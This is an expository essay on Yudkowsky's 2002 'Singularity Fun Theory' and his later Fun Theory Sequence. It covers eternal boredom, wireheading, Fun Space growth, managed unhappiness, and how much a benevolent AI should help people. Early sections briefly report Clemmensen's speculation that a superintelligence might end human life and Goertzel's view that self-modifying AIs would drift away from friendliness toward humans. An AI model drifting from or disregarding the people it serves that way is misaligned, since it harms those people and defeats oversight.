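# Yudkowsky's "Singularity Fun Theory" (2002) and the Fun Theory Sequence that replaced it (2009)

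## The fear of endless boredom, and Yudkowsky's position in 2002

Fun theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the study of how much worthwhile experience there is to be had in a very long life, and what kind of mind could go on having it. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, uses "fun" to mean anything engaging and worth doing, so proving a theorem counts as much as playing a game, and the opposite of fun is boredom rather than seriousness. He has written on the subject twice, in a short essay of January 2002 and in a series of blog posts from December 2008 to January 2009. The essay's web page now opens with a notice that the series has made it obsolete.

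Both works address whether people would run out of things worth doing if they lived for millions of years instead of dying of old age, became far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and learned to rewrite their own emotions. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) phrased this as "Will eternal life be boring?" He also raised the less familiar question of whether such people would have to remove their own capacity for boredom to tolerate living for ever.

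### The mailing lists

In 2002 the people who took this seriously gathered on a few mailing lists. One of these was the Extropians list. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who often argued with Yudkowsky, described the Extropians in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as "a group of transhumanist futurists centered in California". Transhumanists think that people can and should use technology to overcome the current limits of the human body and mind. According to Goertzel, the Extropians wanted every such technology as fast as possible and also wanted to get rid of governments. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), Yudkowsky described the Extropians list at its best as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also reported a recurring complaint that members spent too little time on what to do now.

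Yudkowsky ran a second list himself, called SL4 after Shock Level 4, the top of a scale he had devised for sorting people by how much future technology they can contemplate calmly. According to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, you have probably found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. Level 4 includes superintelligence and the complete redesign of minds. A commenter on the later post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* pointed out that being at ease with an idea is different from believing it, and plenty of SL4 talk was speculation that nobody had to endorse. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. The web directory Curlie preserves the list's rule that every post should have at least one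 of four virtues: intelligence, fun, importance and future shock.

Yudkowsky worked as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The Institute was founded in July 2000, which made much of Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) out of date. That document now carries a notice that it is obsolete.

People on these lists used "Singularity" in several incompatible ways. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What is the singularity?*, traced the word to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found that he could not extrapolate a future containing beings more intelligent than himself. Vinge compared this to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. Other people later applied the word to graphs that shoot up to infinity. One argument for such a graph, which Yudkowsky admits to having entertained half-seriously, starts from computing speeds that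 double every two years. Once the computers do the research, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three months. The intervals never add up to more than four years, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Yudkowsky wanted to restore the older meaning, in which minds more intelligent than any human come into existence and human forecasts stop working from then on.

That definition makes it hard to say what life will be like afterwards. On 19 January 2002, six days before the date on Yudkowsky's essay, the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick reposted to SL4 a paper that another member believed lost, Dan Clemmensen's *Paths to the Singularity* (1996). Clemmensen expected that soon after the Singularity "everything that can be known, will be known". He declined to speculate about life beyond that point. He thought nobody could guess the motives of the resulting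 entity, which he called S. It might, for example, turn the Sun into a neutron star to get a faster computer. It might also end all human life, but he advised readers not to worry about that, and thought it futile to try to build a "good" S on purpose.

Taken at face value, Clemmensen's forecast makes the boredom problem about as bad as it could be, since a mind that knows everything knowable has nothing left to find out. Yudkowsky had already rejected his fatalism about S. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI whose programmers would not have to write out a list of human virtues for it. As Yudkowsky (2002) explained to an SL4 member in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, the AI would reason backwards from particular humans it observed to a general model of altruism, grounded in traits that all humans share.

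Not everyone on the lists thought this would last. Goertzel (2001), in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, expected AIs to find one another more interesting than people, until friendliness to humans was "number 5,347 on their priority list". Yudkowsky had asked him why a Friendly AI would permit its offspring to lose their friendliness. Goertzel replied that an AI seeking to improve itself would try out altered copies, and that he could not vouch for the ninety-ninth generation. The question about boredom is whether people would enjoy themselves in the care of an AI that did turn out well.

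### Three ways to run out

Extropians had been worrying about this for years. In January 1998 a member called Max M, quoted in *Re: Boredom and uploading* (byteboy, 1998), asked whether life wouldn't get boring for someone who had moved into a computer and lived billions of times longer than people do now. byteboy replied with a half-remembered short story about an immortal, all-knowing robot that turns out to be suicidal. In July 2001 a member signing as Zero Powers granted that there would always be something new to learn, but said he would be bored once it took "99.9% of effort to make a 0.1% advance".

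In *Re: Living Forever*, Yudkowsky (2001) called this the pessimistic theory and replied with an optimistic one. He defined Fun Space as the set of activities that a given mind could find engaging and not yet repetitive, and held that it grows exponentially with processing power. If so, a brain with a small multiple of human capacity could live for the present age of the universe, at a trillion times normal speed, without exhausting its Fun Space. A mind whose power grew only as the logarithm of time would never exhaust it, because the exponential of a logarithm is a power of time. Fun Space would therefore keep expanding for as long as the mind lived and, with favourable constants, would expand faster than the mind could use it up.

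Yudkowsky's evidence was thin. He appealed to human history and pointed to an argument on the Institute's website that intelligence had so far risen exponentially with computing power. He also saw a difficulty, which was that a mind might have to grow by some minimum percentage to stay satisfied. Even 1% per subjective century compounds to a factor of roughly 10⁴³ over a million years, and he conceded that such growth would soon require very exotic ways of acquiring matter. He was not much troubled by this, writing that "Our problem is getting to the point where we have this problem."

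Six months later, in the 2002 essay, he had separated the worry into parts that need different answers.

One reason to fear endless boredom is that smarter minds generalise better, so they more readily see two problems as the same problem. A person who has solved the ordinary Rubik's Cube may regard a four-dimensional version as a new puzzle, but Yudkowsky imagines a transhuman, a mind extended well beyond present human abilities, dismissing it as already solved. If this went far enough, every problem would be an instance of one the mind had already solved.

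Self-knowledge could lead to the same result. Yudkowsky borrows the word "autopotent" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a mind with total awareness of itself and total power to modify itself. Such a mind could inspect its own workings down to the simplest mechanical steps. To show why this is alarming, Yudkowsky imagines Carol, a human-level clerk who carries out by hand, one operation at a time, a computation that amounts to a superintelligence having fun. Carol quickly gets bored. An autopotent mind could see itself as Carol does whenever it chose, and might come to find its own fun boring too.

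A person could also run out of new experiences without superintelligence or self-inspection, if the supply is finite and they live long enough. For example, tastes, smells and textures combine into an enormous but finite number of possible meals, and such a person would eventually eat them all. Yudkowsky mentions ten thousand years, or a million.

Answering one of these worries may not answer the others. For example, an endless supply of puzzles would not help a mind that sees them all as the same puzzle, or one that sees the machinery underneath each of them.

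### Switching boredom off

People who can rewrite their emotions could simply delete boredom. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined a word for what is wrong with this, "sphexish", which describes blind repetition. It refers to the digger wasp *Sphex*. In the anecdote that Hofstadter made famous, the wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she checks inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times without noticing the repetition. Humans do notice when they are repeating themselves, and they feel it as boredom. On this view boredom serves as a warning, and the question is whether it is acceptable to remove it.

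The essay's example of somebody who does is Peer, a character in Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994). Peer is a "Copy", a human mind running as software, and a review in Reactor describes him as one "who persistently rewrites who he is". A supervising program he has set up gives him a new passion at random intervals. While the passion is woodwork, he carves more than 160,000 table legs in perfect contentment. Farnell's study of the novel, *Attempting Immortality* (2000), opens with a line in which Egan asks where self-transformation ends and death begins. The question applies to Peer because, if each new passion replaces what he cared about before, it is unclear whether the person who escapes boredom is still the one who set out to.

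A cruder escape from boredom is wireheading, which the 2002 essay calls "blissing out". It means producing pleasure by direct stimulation, without the activity that would normally cause it. *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) had used golf as an example. People presumably play golf because it is fun, and if stimulating their reward centres were much more fun and had no ill effects, there is no reason to suppose that they would insist on playing golf. Bostrom was illustrating the difference between basic and derived values, and did not recommend wireheading.

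Yudkowsky wanted a supply of fun that was "philosophically acceptable", by which he meant that the mind enjoying it had neither blissed out nor turned off its detector for repetition. The essay hardly defends this standard and relies instead on readers finding Peer's workshop faintly horrible, as most probably do. But Peer is happy, so anyone who thinks that only felt satisfaction matters should regard his life as a success and boredom as a fault that is simple to repair. The fear of endless boredom is a deep problem only for people who make the value judgement that some satisfactions are worth more than others that feel just as good.

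### Whether fun was the point

In 2002 Yudkowsky was partway through gradually giving up his earlier views about value. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had treated moral truths as facts that a superintelligence would discover like any others. As the mind rewrote itself, it would lose any goal that had no justification, because once such a goal faded at any stage, nothing would bring it back. He gave an 85% chance that this outcome becomes certain at some level of intelligence. He thought that people who expected to go on enjoying chocolate after the Singularity were engaged in wishful thinking.

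Yudkowsky wrote that "superintelligences don't get bored", since they can hand dull work to subroutines, and that human emotions would not survive in a sufficiently powerful mind anyway. People too nervous to change could stay behind on the fringes, in a refuge he named after Egan's Permutation City, "safe, but not transhuman". He also gave a "moderate" probability to the superintelligence concluding that no goal has any value, and stopping. The experience of pleasure was the most plausible candidate he could find for a goal that might be objectively valid. If it were valid, blissing out would be uncomfortably close to the right answer.

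In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky assumes the opposite, that some part of the human emotional make-up lasts indefinitely, and admits that this makes the whole discussion "rather shaky". He keeps the older view as a proviso near the end. If there is an objective morality, he writes, then fun "could and probably would" turn out to have nothing to do with the real problem, and the essay would be irrelevant. A reader still persuaded by the 1998 argument would draw that conclusion.

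Yudkowsky did not claim to know that an objective morality existed. In *Re: ethics is knowable*, he complained about people who claim to prove that everyone must do X by showing that X serves Y, which proves nothing unless Y is itself desirable. The same objection applies to fun. In the essay, he concedes that an appetite for novel puzzles, viewed from a high enough level, is as arbitrary as an appetite for fat, and he leaves open whether anything could remove that arbitrariness. He later gave up the idea that there was a morality for superintelligences to discover, and with it the proviso.

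### Early readers

The essay is dated 25 January 2002, and members of the Extropians list were discussing it by 27 January. That day, Rafal Smigrodzki (2002), in *RE: Singularity Fun Theory (was: Ethical basics)*, replied to a sentence in which Yudkowsky worried that a friendly universe would leave little room for altruism. Smigrodzki doubted that the universe would ever be so friendly, because more complex beings can break down in more ways. A stone can only crack or melt, while guilt can ruin a human. And if some corner of the universe did become perfectly safe, he saw no reason to keep valuing altruism there, since humans value it only because it once helped them survive. This is the arbitrariness problem again, applied to altruism, which most people would be much sorrier to lose than a taste for fat. Smigrodzki still liked the arguments for transhuman fun and hoped to try some of the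 solutions one day.

The subject came up again in May, when Eugen Leitl, another Extropian, asked what would be left to do once a civilisation was using every atom and all the available energy. Robert Bradbury suggested exploring the space of possible nanotechnology, or inventing new art until it became uninteresting, and then pressing the suspend button "until your protons decay". In *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied only "You have fun", with a link to the essay.

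## What the 2002 essay argued

Yudkowsky looks for one activity that a mind could enjoy forever without blissing out or switching off its boredom, since a single inexhaustible kind of fun is enough to show that eternal life need not be boring. He does not try to define fun in general or predict what transhumans will do all day. His candidate is solving complex, new problems that break into subproblems, which break into smaller ones in turn. Proving a large theorem would qualify, but adding up a very long column of figures would not, because each step is much like the last.

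He also wants the computing power that fun requires to stay within reason. Hofstadter used the term "jumping out of the system" for noticing the rules one has been following and stepping outside them. If each new bit of fun required another such jump, it might also require exponentially more computing power than the last, and even a very powerful mind would soon not have enough to continue.

### Watching one's own machinery

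Carol, the clerk who gets bored working through a superintelligence's computations by hand, attends only to the repetitive steps and never sees what they add up to. An autopotent mind would see both. Yudkowsky points out that it would seldom want to look at every step, because becoming aware of a computation takes many further computations. It might instead have something like a sense organ for its own lowest level, which reported only unusual events. He would exempt any remaining routine watching from boredom, just as nobody finds it tedious that their visual cortex processes the same sort of signal all day. If the mind had some special reason to give the low level its full attention, ordinary boredom could apply.

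This still switches boredom off, which is what seemed wrong with Peer and his table legs. However, Peer can no longer tire of what he spends his life doing, while the autopotent mind could still tire of its activities and would lose only its boredom with the mechanism underneath. This distinction seems worth drawing to me, but the essay contains no rule for which levels a mind may exempt from boredom, and a mind that can rewrite itself could exempt higher levels too whenever it got bored.

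Yudkowsky came close to supplying such a rule in *Re: The Quest for the Purpose of Life* (2002), five days after the date on the essay. Phil Osborn, another member of the Extropians list, had observed that the fifteenth candy bar adds much less than the first, and wondered whether a life stays interesting only if pleasure keeps growing, the growth keeps accelerating, the acceleration keeps accelerating, and so on without end. Yudkowsky replied that the exponential function eˣ meets this condition trivially and is no harder to predict than x². A mind that watched its own running total of pleasure would get bored with either curve equally fast.

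To keep the pleasure total surprising, the mind would need it to follow something like the busy beaver function, which gives the largest number of marks that a simple computing machine with N internal states can print before it halts. The values Yudkowsky listed begin 1, 4, 6, 13 and at least 4,098. He doubted that any technology could increase pleasure that fast. He therefore exempted the pleasure total from boredom, along with the ones and zeroes at the bottom, because repetition seems unavoidable in both places even in theory.

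This rule may permit too much. Someone who eats forever will also inevitably repeat meals, so the rule might imply that they need never get bored with food. Yudkowsky could answer that a mind can give up eating but will always have a lowest level.

### One puzzle with 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions

A Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Seeing them all at one per second would take about 1.4 trillion years, roughly a hundred times the age of the universe. But nobody gets anything like that much fun out of a Cube, because once a player has a general method (a set of move sequences that works from any starting position), all of those scrambles are the same problem. Yudkowsky grants that solving another one might still be pleasant or relaxing, but most of the fun was in finding the method.

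To get more out of the Cube, the player has to invent a new game. In Yudkowsky's example, someone scrambles the Cube by only a few turns and the player tries to reverse exactly those turns. The three-turn version is still a new game, although it is tiny compared with the original because only 3,240 positions lie exactly three turns from the solved Cube (counting a half turn as one).

The number of positions is therefore a poor measure of the amount of fun. Fun depends on how many problems the player cannot already handle, which varies from player to player. Yudkowsky also uses this point to answer the fear that better generalisers get bored sooner. Human-level challenges would easily bore transhumans, he argues, but transhumans would have harder ones. Humans tire of problems that could occupy an ape for years, yet they have not run out of things to think about.

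### Does the supply keep up?

The theory works only if harder problems are plentiful. In his message to Osborn, Yudkowsky accepted that a mind must eventually exhaust any finite Fun Space, so his hope still depended on growth. In the essay, he claimed that Fun Space grows exponentially as intelligence increases linearly.

The essay's argument rests partly on arithmetic. If a string of bits specifies a problem, each added bit doubles the number of possible specifications. Ten bits allow 1,024 specifications, and twenty bits allow 1,048,576.

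But most of these specifications describe nothing anyone would enjoy. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself, so nearly all long strings are close to random noise, with no structure for a solver to discover. Many of the others are duplicates. Specifying one position of the Rubik's Cube takes 66 bits, and this way of counting treats every scramble as a separate problem, although they are all the same problem to a player with a general method. Without the noise and the duplicates, the number of enjoyable problems might grow quickly or slowly with length. If it grew as the square of the length, for example, going from ten bits to twenty would raise it from 100 to 400, while the number of specifications would rise from about a thousand to about a million.

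Yudkowsky concedes that he would need a more mathematical theory than he has to show that comprehensible problems, or fun, grow exponentially. He relies instead on the step from ape to human, which made old problems trivial and opened up a larger set of new ones.

The change from apes to humans is a single step, and nobody has measured the fun on either side of it. It also combines greater intelligence with language and writing, which let each person inherit games and sciences that other people invented. A very clever human who grew up alone might have quite a small Fun Space. A "linear increase in intelligence" is also hard to define without a scale that measures intelligence in equal steps, and a different scale could turn the same growth into a straight line. In 2001, Yudkowsky had instead related Fun Space to processing power, which engineers can at least measure.

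The comparison with apes is a better argument against the opposite fear, that each small addition to Fun Space would require an exponential increase in intelligence. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans seem to have far more than three or four times as many interesting things to do. This is decent evidence about the range between apes and humans, but weak evidence about anything beyond it. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) later discussed which parts of fun space are accessible to various types of mind.

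### Food, sex and puzzles

Even new abstract puzzles might not hold anyone's interest for a million years, and Yudkowsky thinks that fun also has to involve feelings. He describes human pleasures as products of separate drives that suited our ancestors' circumstances, and refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for background. Fat tastes better than lettuce because fifty thousand years ago it did more to keep people alive. Anyone able to redesign a mind could connect such drives to something else, and so has to decide what to connect them to.

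Yudkowsky starts with eating, and calls the set of all possible meals Food Space. Choosing ten ingredients from a hundred gives about 17 trillion dishes, enough for three a day for 16 billion years. But people generalise about food as they do about Rubik's Cube, so the ten-thousandth stew is unlikely to feel very new.

Yudkowsky also complains that eating no longer involves any accomplishment. People once had to hunt or gather their dinner. The nearest modern equivalent he can think of is working extra hard to afford a fancy meal, and he suspects that nobody does this except for a date. He suggests that people put up with the repetition because humans, who had to eat every day, evolved a weak sense of boredom about food.

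Newcomers to transhumanism often asked whether they would lose the pleasures of eating once they had uploaded, that is, moved their minds into a computer. Yudkowsky grades the possible remedies by how philosophically "enlightened" they are:

- Switching on the sensation of good taste with nothing to taste, or stimulating the pleasure centre directly, is the least enlightened of all.
- Eating a million bags of virtual potato chips without gaining weight is "very philosophically unenlightened".
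- Trying every good meal until Food Space runs out is slightly better.
- Connecting the food drive to some entirely nonhuman sense is more adventurous, but if the new sense is no more complex than taste, it will get boring at the same rate.

The ranking follows from the standard he began with, since wireheading leaves a mind nothing to discover and nothing to achieve.

An engineer could instead borrow from sex, attaching the emotions that make it pleasurable to solving a Rubik's Cube. Yudkowsky objects that the Cube is probably less complex than sex and is a game for one player. The pleasure would also continue after the puzzle stopped being a challenge, so a player who already had a general method could go on enjoying scramble after scramble, as Peer does with his woodwork.

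### Attaching the feelings to the problem

Yudkowsky proposes connecting modified drives to an unlimited supply of new problems, and calls the result an Infinite Fun Space. The new drive would have to reward progress on subproblems, and on the smaller problems inside them, rather than give a single burst of pleasure when the whole problem is solved. Hunger already works in a similar way, since people enjoy the smell, the taste and the chewing instead of receiving one jolt in proportion to the calories. If the mind could tell how close it was to finishing a subproblem, tension and anticipation would build as it got closer.

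There are two restrictions on rewarding subproblems. First, the subproblems must come from a set large enough that their patterns are almost always new, or the mind would keep collecting the same few rewards. Second, work on the parts must come with the joy of discovering something new at the highest level. Rewarding a player for each completed layer of the Cube would meet both restrictions while the player was still working out a method, but neither once the player had found one.

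He thinks the social emotions could work the same way, through multiplayer games that keep getting more complex. He says little about what these games would be like, but they matter a good deal to his discussion of love.

### Altruism when nobody needs help

Some emotions are hard to carry over into a good future because, in Yudkowsky's words, they are "artifacts of a hostile universe". If the future goes well, nobody will ever be in enough danger to need rescuing. He admits that plenty of people today never save their spouse's life and do not feel deprived, but he worries about a world in which nobody could do anything for a loved one that the loved one could not do alone.

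Altruism towards a loved one is possible only if that person badly wants something and can't get it without help. Yudkowsky thinks a social game could create this situation. His example is helping a loved one conquer a kingdom in EverQuest, an online role-playing game. The help means much only if failing would make the loved one unhappy. So transhumans must either keep a few unfulfilled desires and a limited amount of unhappiness, or adjust their emotions until giving someone a large benefit feels as satisfying as preventing a disaster.

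He prefers a more intricate version, in which the loved one feels unhappy about lacking a kingdom only if her supervising software predicts that she will one day win one, perhaps a very long time later. He calls this "managed unhappiness", and he is not sure that he wants it. The fact that some valued emotions depend on people sometimes being unhappy may be a poor reason to bring unhappiness into a world that could do without it. (If Smigrodzki was right that transhumans will have plenty of real afflictions, nobody will need to arrange any.)

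Yudkowsky also considers whether unhappiness is real if the sufferer could switch it off. Knowing about the switch might make the unhappiness worse, or make a helper feel that the problem was artificial. He suggests editing either the feeling that only unavoidable suffering counts or the temptation to use the switch. He responds in much the same way to Goertzel's remark that the uncontrollability of emotions is "part of their essential charm". If an emotion seems fake to people because they know they could control it, they can remove that association.

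Yudkowsky is much less willing to edit feelings in simulated rescues. Suppose someone relives episodes of *The X-Files* as Scully and saves Mulder, a puppet worked by an AI. The usual suggestion was to erase the player's memory that this is a simulation. Yudkowsky asks whether the player without those memories is still the person who consented. A frightened Scully who did not know the truth might have a right to be taken out, and might then refuse to have her old memories restored. Alternatively, she could keep her memories but have her emotions changed so that she was just as desperate to save a Mulder she knew to be a puppet. He thinks this may cross the line into self-delusion, and would prefer the multiplayer game.

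Both kinds of editing stop a piece of knowledge from weakening a feeling, so it is not obvious why one is acceptable and the other is not. The best defence is probably that the EverQuest case involves a real person who really wants the kingdom, while Scully is desperate about a danger that does not exist. Yudkowsky does not say this explicitly, and his own solution nearly fails this test, because the loved one's unhappiness is genuine but exists partly so that somebody else can relieve it.

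Yudkowsky would not mind if altruism became very rare, as long as everyone had the chance to perform at least one altruistic act. He thinks emotions that depend on personal danger can disappear entirely, and he sees no loss of meaning in a life without any fear of snakes.

### What the argument leaves open

Yudkowsky admits most of the weaknesses, including the shaky assumption about human emotions, the arbitrariness of the drives, and the lack of a full mathematical analysis. He argues that the human appetite for fat is also arbitrary, and repetitive as well, so transhumans would still be better off than people are now. He wants to show only that the boredom problem has at least one solution that humans can understand, and does not claim that transhumans would choose it.

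Yudkowsky describes that solution inconsistently and does not mention it. Near the start, he calls his account of fun "sufficient" rather than "necessary" and allows that there may be other kinds. Later he proposes that emotional involvement in an ever-expanding space of new problems is a "necessary and sufficient condition" for inexhaustible and acceptable fun. If it were necessary, no other kind of fun could be both inexhaustible and acceptable, and he gives no argument for that. Endless friendship or contemplation, for example, would not qualify unless it turned out to be a form of problem-solving.

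This is probably careless wording. The main argument works without the word "necessary", because it requires only one inexhaustible kind of fun. It relies instead on the claim of sufficiency, which assumes without proof that Fun Space grows.

The essay ends with a warning to novelists. Yudkowsky does not think anyone can use the theory to write stories of daily life after the Singularity that present-day readers would enjoy. Living well in that world requires emotional adjustments that these readers have not had, so stories set in our own world will probably make more emotional sense to them. He blames this on readers' emotions, which are adapted to a hostile universe, and denies that the transhuman world would be boring.

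If Yudkowsky is right, whether a reader finds the future he describes dull or attractive is not good evidence for or against it. Yet elsewhere in the essay he relies on the judgment of unadjusted readers, when he expects them to see that a thousand years of carving table legs would be a bad way to live.

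## The posts of 2008 and 2009, and what they changed

Yudkowsky returned to the subject almost seven years later on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that he and the economist Robin Hanson had written since November 2006. He published *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* on 17 December 2008, then added a post every day or two for five weeks. LessWrong's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts, including a short story, and dates the last, *Higher Purpose*, to 23 January 2009. Yudkowsky published an index on 25 January and *31 Laws of Fun*, which condenses the series into advice for novelists and futurists, on 26 January. According to the EA Forum, he founded LessWrong in early March and seeded it with his Overcoming Bias posts, which is why the notice on the 2002 essay sends readers there.

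In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky tried to show that at least one inexhaustible kind of fun exists. In the series, he tries to describe a good future in enough detail that somebody might want to live in it. He was partly answering George Orwell, who complained in "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun" (1943) that nobody would want to live in the perfect worlds that writers invent. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page quotes Orwell's remark that the Christian Heaven, as people usually picture it, "would attract nobody". In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Orwell calls the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, dreary creatures who are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss".

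Yudkowsky thought the complaint had practical consequences, because people who cannot imagine a future worth having may not work towards one. He blamed this failure partly on people imagining the moment they hear the good news instead of daily life afterwards. "You'll never have to work again" is wonderful news to an exhausted peasant, but he thought people should judge a utopia by an ordinary day long after the news has worn off. In *The Uses of Fun (Theory)* he also used the theory to argue against religion. If we can list the ways a benevolent designer would have improved human life, and our world lacks most of them, then it probably had no such designer.

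### Challenge and novelty

*High Challenge* (2008) begins with the old prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. But games take effort, so by the same logic people will write software to play the hard parts. Making the games easier would be simpler still, until the player just stares forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky would rather remove low-quality work to make room for high-quality work.

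Yudkowsky does not think effort is always worth keeping. If an alien offered a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, a researcher who had spent twenty years looking for one should buy it. But a cure is a goal people can finish, so it can't occupy a civilisation indefinitely. He thinks a lasting occupation requires people to value whole histories ("4D states") as well as how things stand at one moment ("3D states"). A commenter objected that the distinction makes no difference, because the state of the world at one moment already includes everybody's memories. But memories can be false. A runner with implanted memories of winning a race could match a real winner in every present detail, and Yudkowsky thinks people may reasonably care which one they are.

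Yudkowsky still rejects wireheading. In 2002 he mostly relied on readers to share his distaste for it. Now he briefly explains that he, as a human, does not wish to become a happy blob. A race matters to him only if the rivals are real, the runner's own effort counts, and somebody is there to experience it. His standard therefore depends on what people want on reflection, and some people want other things. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* (2008) was "more horrified by the prospect of spending eternity proving theorems" than by artificial bliss.

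*Complex Novelty* is the post closest to the 2002 essay. It reuses the Rubik's Cube and Peer with his table legs, and Yudkowsky says the whole series could be read as his reply to Egan. He takes the passage about the table legs to mean that Peer has done some group theory, written his operas, understood consciousness and then run out of better things to do. Another commenter pointed out that Peer's supervising program chooses his passions at random, so the table legs may have come up by chance. That seems the better reading of the novel, but it does not affect how large Fun Space is.

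Yudkowsky's answer is more careful in these posts. Enjoyable problems lie between the trivial and the impossible, and learning changes which problems are trivial and which are impossible. Solving one problem makes others that teach the same lesson less fun, but it also brings harder problems within reach, as when experience with a Rubik's Cube makes it easier to invent group theory. He no longer relies on Fun Space growing exponentially. He writes that even if it grew only as the square of N, where N is the size of the problems a brain can represent, there would be far more fun than anyone could use before moving on to a larger mind.

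This is a much weaker assumption, but whether the fun runs out still depends on how fast people use it up. Suppose N rises by one a year and the fun available is N² units. After a thousand years the total is a million units, and a person who uses ten units a year has used only ten thousand. But Yudkowsky also says that smarter minds learn faster and so exhaust each problem sooner. If the rate of use rises in proportion to N, the total used also grows as N², and whether the person runs out depends on constants that nobody knows. If the rate rises faster than that, they eventually run out.

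In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky returned to a difficulty he had dismissed in 2001, that a mind might need compound growth to stay satisfied. He now concluded that minds that needed exponentially more resources to live well would last only thousands of years, even with a galaxy's resources.

He also found a new use for the busy beaver function, which he had earlier used to show that pleasure could not grow fast enough to stay surprising. This version gives the most steps a simple machine with N states can run before it halts. The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Yudkowsky gave 47,176,870 as the likely value for five, and an online collaboration proved it in 2024.

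No program can compute the function for every N. If one could, it could also determine whether any given machine ever halts. It would run the machine for as many steps as the longest-running halting machine of the same size, and if the machine was still running after that, it would never halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all machines, so no general method can reduce them all to solved problems.

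This answers the fear of the super-generaliser better than anything in the essay, where Yudkowsky had relied on the comparison with apes. He calls it suggestive rather than conclusive, since working through the machines would take an unimaginably long time. The argument also does not show whether the work would be enjoyable. One commenter could not see why the *n*th random mathematical problem was any better than the *n*th table leg.

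"Singularity Fun Theory" (2002) exempted a mind's lowest-level machinery from boredom. Yudkowsky kept that exemption, and *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) extended it to the mind's highest aims.

### Control over one's own life

In the 2002 essay, Yudkowsky did not worry that helpful AIs might leave people with nothing of their own to do. By 2009 this was one of his main concerns, even with a benevolent AI.

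*Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two ways help can go wrong. People may rely on it so completely that they stop trying, like some heirs to large trust funds. Or the help may be so exact that trying makes no difference. Suppose an AI ensures that you end up with at least a million dollars. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, gives you $250 and leaves. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money yourself. But if it had predicted that you would earn nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so being lazy could not have left you poorer. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI would interfere less with your life if it gave you a million dollars whatever you were going to earn. That gift is four thousand times as large, but every dollar you earned would add to your total.

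He worried that this made human preferences depend on the exact reasoning inside the AI. A commenter suggested a neater version that depends on the AI's behaviour instead, specifically on how it would have acted if you had put in more or less effort. This seems right.

Yudkowsky's tentative remedy is a world with better rules and no further meddling. He got the idea from legal precedent, which lets people plan because they can predict what the courts will do. He observes that people pray to gods, but they learn how gravity works and build aeroplanes. An AI could set up improved rules, simple enough to understand, and then leave people to use them as best they could. This passes the test in the money example, because somebody who does nothing under fixed rules does end up worse off. Another commenter doubted that the rules could stay simple, since rules that served complicated human interests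 might need something intelligent to apply them. The reply was that people can predict judges because they think the way judges do, which would be no help if the judge were far more intelligent than any human.

*Amputation of Destiny*, which LessWrong dates to 29 December 2008, illustrates the same worry with fiction. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, the lion Aslan does the important work and the four children become hangers-on. The humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels are in much the same position beside their superintelligent Minds. Yudkowsky's rule in *31 Laws of Fun* is either to keep such beings off the humans' playing field or to change people so they do not mind being unnecessary.

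He also became more suspicious of choice. The 2002 essay had proposed editing away the feeling that avoidable unhappiness is fake. In *Harmful Options* he treats a similar feeling as a reason not to offer some choices. He thinks a video game is less fun when an easier route is always in view, even for a player who never takes it.

### Other people

In 2002 Yudkowsky hoped to sustain the social emotions with increasingly complex multiplayer games. He later objected that a series of excellent games is not a life story, because nothing in one episode has consequences for the next. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* replied that Yudkowsky was assuming nothing could carry over from one virtual experience to another. Yudkowsky had already partly answered this in the essay, where he noted that the respect of a community could itself be a game with real stakes.

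In the posts, Yudkowsky says more about why other people matter. Other minds are among the most complicated things people deal with, and sympathy makes dealing with them different from operating a machine. He therefore opposes artificially perfect romantic partners, which would make human life simpler. He would rather nudge what men and women are like, and what they want, until the mismatch between them became solvable. He also thinks that people suffer from comparing themselves with billions of strangers. Our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where a larger share of people could be the best at something and have a say in the group's decisions.

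The essay's hardest problem was how people could be altruistic in a world where nobody needs rescuing. Yudkowsky had suggested managed unhappiness, which meant arranging for somebody to be miserable until a loved one could help. In *Higher Purpose* he accepts that a good future will have few victims and looks for other things beyond themselves that people could care about. He suggests friends and family, truth and freedom, and in *31 Laws of Fun* he adds common projects. These are more attractive than managed unhappiness, but they do not explain how anyone could do something for a loved one that the loved one could not do alone, which was the essay's original puzzle. Yudkowsky seems to have decided that a good life does not depend on solving it.

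### Altering minds and removing pain

The essay's solution to boredom depends on rewiring emotions. *31 Laws of Fun* has almost the opposite rule, which is to try changing the environment before altering minds, and then to prefer small mental changes to large ones.

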